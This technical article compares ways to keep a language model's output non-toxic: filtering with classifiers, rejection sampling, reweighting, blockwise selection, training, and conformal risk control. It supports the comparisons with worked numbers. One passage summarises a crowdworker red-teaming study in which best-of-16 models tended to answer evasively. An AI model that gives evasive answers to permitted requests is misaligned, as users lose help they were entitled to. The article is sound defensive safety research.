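In the test where every text had to contain "amazing", the base model's acceptance rate was 0.0023, which corresponds to 6.1 nats. Filtering the base model gives the ideal distribution, so the 6.1 nats reflect only the number of draws needed. After training, the acceptance rate was 0.416, which corresponds to 0.9 nats, and the released texts were 0.6 nats from the ideal. The trained system therefore needed about 180 times fewer draws, with a small distortion in its output. Its texts were also nearly as varied as the ideal, with an average similarity between pairs of 0.372, compared with 0.365 for the ideal distribution and 0.488 when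 the team only prompted the model to use the word. A crude sampler that added "amazing" as the last token whenever it was missing never had to redraw, but its texts were 6.1 nats from the ideal.

The second test is closer to a toxicity filter because it applies a threshold to a classifier's score. A GPT-2 model fine-tuned on short stories had to continue sad openings so that the last sentence scored above 0.98 for joy. Training on 1.5 million samples raised the acceptance rate from 0.005 to 0.306.

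Counting only the samples drawn, training would save as many as it used after about 1,900 released texts in the "amazing" test, which used 800,000 samples, and after about 7,600 in the story test. These figures are far below 5 million because every query in the tests was hard, while only one in a hundred was hard in the mixed traffic. The story test also used only five openings, and a chatbot would need training on a much wider range of prompts. Kim and colleagues say that simple rejection sampling is enough when the base model's acceptance rate is already high.

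### The filter needs its own classifier

GUARD guarantees that every released answer passes the filter. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an answer can still be undesirable if the filter misjudges it, and training against the same classifier does not fix this.

If training and filtering both use the earlier classifier, residual toxicity on the toe prompt stays at 2.6%. If the filter instead uses a second classifier that also catches 90% of toxic answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, and its errors are independent of the first one's, residual toxicity falls to about 0.28%. Real classifiers share some errors, so the improvement would be smaller, but a builder who has two good classifiers should still keep one out of training and use it for the filter.

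### What the filter can't restore

Filtering a trained model's output gives a different distribution from filtering the base model's output. In the earlier example, 75% of the base model's jokes that passed the filter were about furniture and 25% were about the dark. Suppose training changes this split to 90% and 10%. The filter leaves the new split unchanged because all of these jokes pass.

Reweighting can correct it. The system accepts each passing answer with a probability proportional to p(y)/π(y), the ratio of its probability under the base model to its probability under the trained model. Here it would keep every joke about the dark and one in three jokes about furniture, which restores the three-to-one ratio. This requires 2.5 times as many draws, plus a pass through the base model to score each passing answer.

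Exact reweighting is impractical for long answers. If training makes every token of a certain kind of answer 1% less likely, a 500-token answer of that kind becomes about 150 times less likely, and restoring its original share could take 150 times as many draws.

Capping the weights saves compute but leaves some of the distortion. Kim and colleagues tested this on a deliberately poor trained model. Halving the divergence from the ideal distribution took 1.36 times as much computation as plain filtering, and cutting it to a tenth took almost ten times as much. They measured the divergence only by where "amazing" appeared in the text, which understates the true figure.

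Reweighting takes a lot of compute, and for a chatbot it is often undesirable too. If the same training also made the model more helpful, reweighting to restore the base model's distribution would undo that improvement.

The distortion matters more when training makes some subjects or dialects rarer. Suppose 10% of the base model's passing love stories are about gay couples, but only 2% of the trained model's are. Comparing the trained model's candidates with its released answers won't reveal this drop, because it happened before the filter. Auditors therefore need to keep the base model and compare the released answers with the base model's passing answers. To measure the whole distortion, they can average ln(p(y)/π(y)) over the base model's passing answers and add ln(a_π/a), which gives KL(q ‖ q_π).

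### Filtering and training compared

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, tested filtering and training separately. They asked 324 crowdworkers to provoke harmful replies from four types of chat model in three sizes, up to 52 billion parameters, and collected 38,961 attempts. One type used best-of-16, with a preference model ranking the candidates. The team trained another with reinforcement learning to maximise the same preference model's scores.

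The best-of-16 models were the hardest to provoke into harmful replies at every size, by the crowdworkers' own ratings, but they tended to answer evasively. The models trained with reinforcement learning became harder to provoke as their size increased, and at 52 billion parameters their average harmlessness score was no different from that of best-of-16. Models of both kinds still gave many harmful replies.

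The tie at 52 billion parameters is weak evidence, because the same preference model ranked the candidates, guided the training and gave the harmlessness scores. The crowdworkers' ratings don't have this problem, but they are subjective. When other people reviewed a sample of the attempts, agreement on their success was only 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the tie is real, it favours training for a large model with a lot of traffic, since best-of-16 generates 16 replies for every one it releases. Ganguli and colleagues didn't test the two methods together.

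A 2026 comparison, *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, also favours training, though by a smaller margin. Safe RLHF gave a 3-billion-parameter Llama model the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness. Best-of-n, with the penalty weight λ set on a small sample of prompts, did best among the methods that leave the model's weights unchanged. Separate reward and cost models scored it as more helpful than SafeDPO, a simpler training method, and competitive on harmlessness. CD-Q was the strongest method that steers token by token, but all such methods lowered the model's helpfulness score.

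The choice of judge affected these results. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the best-of-n answers hardly changed with λ, even though the reward and cost models' scores changed a lot. Its ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models, so they probably reflected overall quality. A builder who uses a language model to compare a filter with a trained model could easily miss a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness.

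That comparison was about quality rather than compute. Theory doesn't settle the question either, because the optimality proof by Sriraman and Block doesn't cover training.

Mudgal and colleagues come closer to a comparison at equal compute. They compared blockwise selection on an untrained model with best-of-n on a model trained with DPO, giving both the same number of candidates (4, 8 or 16). When the goal was longer replies, blockwise selection did better at the same KL divergence, and its advantage grew with the number of candidates. For helpfulness and harmlessness, they applied both methods to the DPO model with four candidates, and the results were about equal. These comparisons include the compute for generating answers but not for training.

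Training also reduced the number of candidates that selection needed. At a divergence of about 5 nats, blockwise selection on the DPO model needed 8 candidate blocks to match what the model without DPO achieved with 32. DPO and selection each contributed about half of that divergence. Selection used the existing value function without retraining it for the DPO model, so a builder may be able to keep a value function after training, though this would need testing on toxicity.

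### Training with the later selection in mind

Ordinary training aims to improve a single sampled answer, which isn't the right goal if the system will select among several. In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024) adjust the reward to suit the selection. For each prompt, they draw 100 answers from the starting model and give every new answer a rank u, the share of those 100 that score worse. They then train with a reward computed from u, using a formula that depends on how the system will select among the answers.

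If best-of-4 sampling will follow training, the reward is e^(10u). The best answer gets about 22,000 and the median answer 148, so the model learns to produce some excellent answers, even if others are weak. If an attacker will draw several answers and use the worst, the reward is −e^(−10u). The worst answer gets −1, the median about −0.007 and the best nearly 0, so the model learns mainly to avoid its worst answers.

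Compared with the strongest existing method, the first reward raised the best-of-4 win rate by up to 3% for helpfulness and up to 8% for summaries. The second raised the worst-of-4 win rate for harmlessness by up to 5%. A larger model judged the wins, and its judgments matched human preferences about 77% of the time. The second reward is more relevant to toxicity, because a user who wants abusive text can keep trying.

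### Changing the tolerance without retraining

A developer may want a cautious system for schools and a more permissive one for novelists. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) meets different risk tolerances with the same two models, a cautious model known to be safe enough and an improved model whose risk is unknown.

Their method weights each labelled answer from the cautious model by the ratio of its probability under the improved model to its probability under the cautious one. It uses these weights to estimate the risk under different caps on the ratio, picks a cap that keeps the average risk within the chosen tolerance, and enforces that cap by rejection sampling. Raising the cap moves the result from nearly the cautious model to nearly the improved one. Changing the tolerance requires recalibration and may require more draws, but no training. They tested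 the method on active learning and the design of biological molecules, so its value for toxicity is unproven.

Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, calibrate the filter's threshold instead and build the fallback into the distribution. They treat the model as if it abstained with a small probability β on every draw, and an abstention always passes. The share of queries that end in an abstention is then

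β / (β + (1 − β) × a).

With β at 1%, the abstention rate is 1% at an acceptance rate of 0.95, 2% at 0.5 and 67% at 0.005. In the mixed traffic, training would therefore cut abstentions on the hard prompts from 67% to 2%.

The threshold is chosen from labelled samples of the unfiltered model, so that the average rate of bad answers stays below a limit. In tests on biographies and maths problems, this method met the target for factual accuracy and gave more useful answers than deleting doubtful claims afterwards. But controlling rare harms would take a great deal of labelling. In the idealised form of the rule, calibration with n labelled prompts adds at least 1/(n + 1) to the estimated rate, so certifying a rate of one in 100,000 would take at least 100,000 labelled prompts.

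### Which method suits which situation

For long answers, combining methods can change which choice is best. In the earlier example, a 5,000-token answer took 149 full drafts. If training lowers each token's chance of making the answer toxic from 0.1% to 0.01%, that falls to 1.65 drafts, or about 8,200 tokens. Checking every 50 tokens without training takes about 5,300 tokens, and doing both takes about 5,030. Blockwise checks alone bring most of the saving when a classifier can spot the fault in the block where it occurs, but training helps more when the fault becomes visible only later.

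The table assumes that the builder has a reasonably accurate classifier and can test the system on its own prompts.

| Situation | Filter | Value function | Training | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low traffic | Best choice, because there is nothing to train and few draws to pay for | Seldom worthwhile, because generating its training data can take more compute than it saves | Seldom worthwhile, because too few queries repay the cost | Good if someone else has already trained a suitable model |
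| Long answers | Poor on its own, because one fault wastes a whole draft and the user has to wait | Good, because the system can redraw one block and show text early | Helpful, because faults become rarer, but nothing checks the answer | Best choice, because blockwise checks catch the faults that remain after training |
| Rare but severe harm | Essential, because it checks every answer and can return a fallback | Weak on its own, because it sees few examples of the harm | Weak on its own, because it seldom samples the harm and can't rule it out | Best choice, if the filter's classifier played no part in training |
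| No access to weights | Best choice, because it needs only the finished text | Limited to blockwise selection, and only if the provider lets the system continue a partial answer | Possible only if the provider offers fine-tuning | Practical when the provider has already trained the model and the builder adds a filter |
| Changing policy | Best choice, because the builder can change the threshold or classifier at once | Workable, because the builder can relabel stored answers and retrain a small model | Slow, because every change needs a new training run and new tests | Good if training covers the stable rules and the filter covers those that change |
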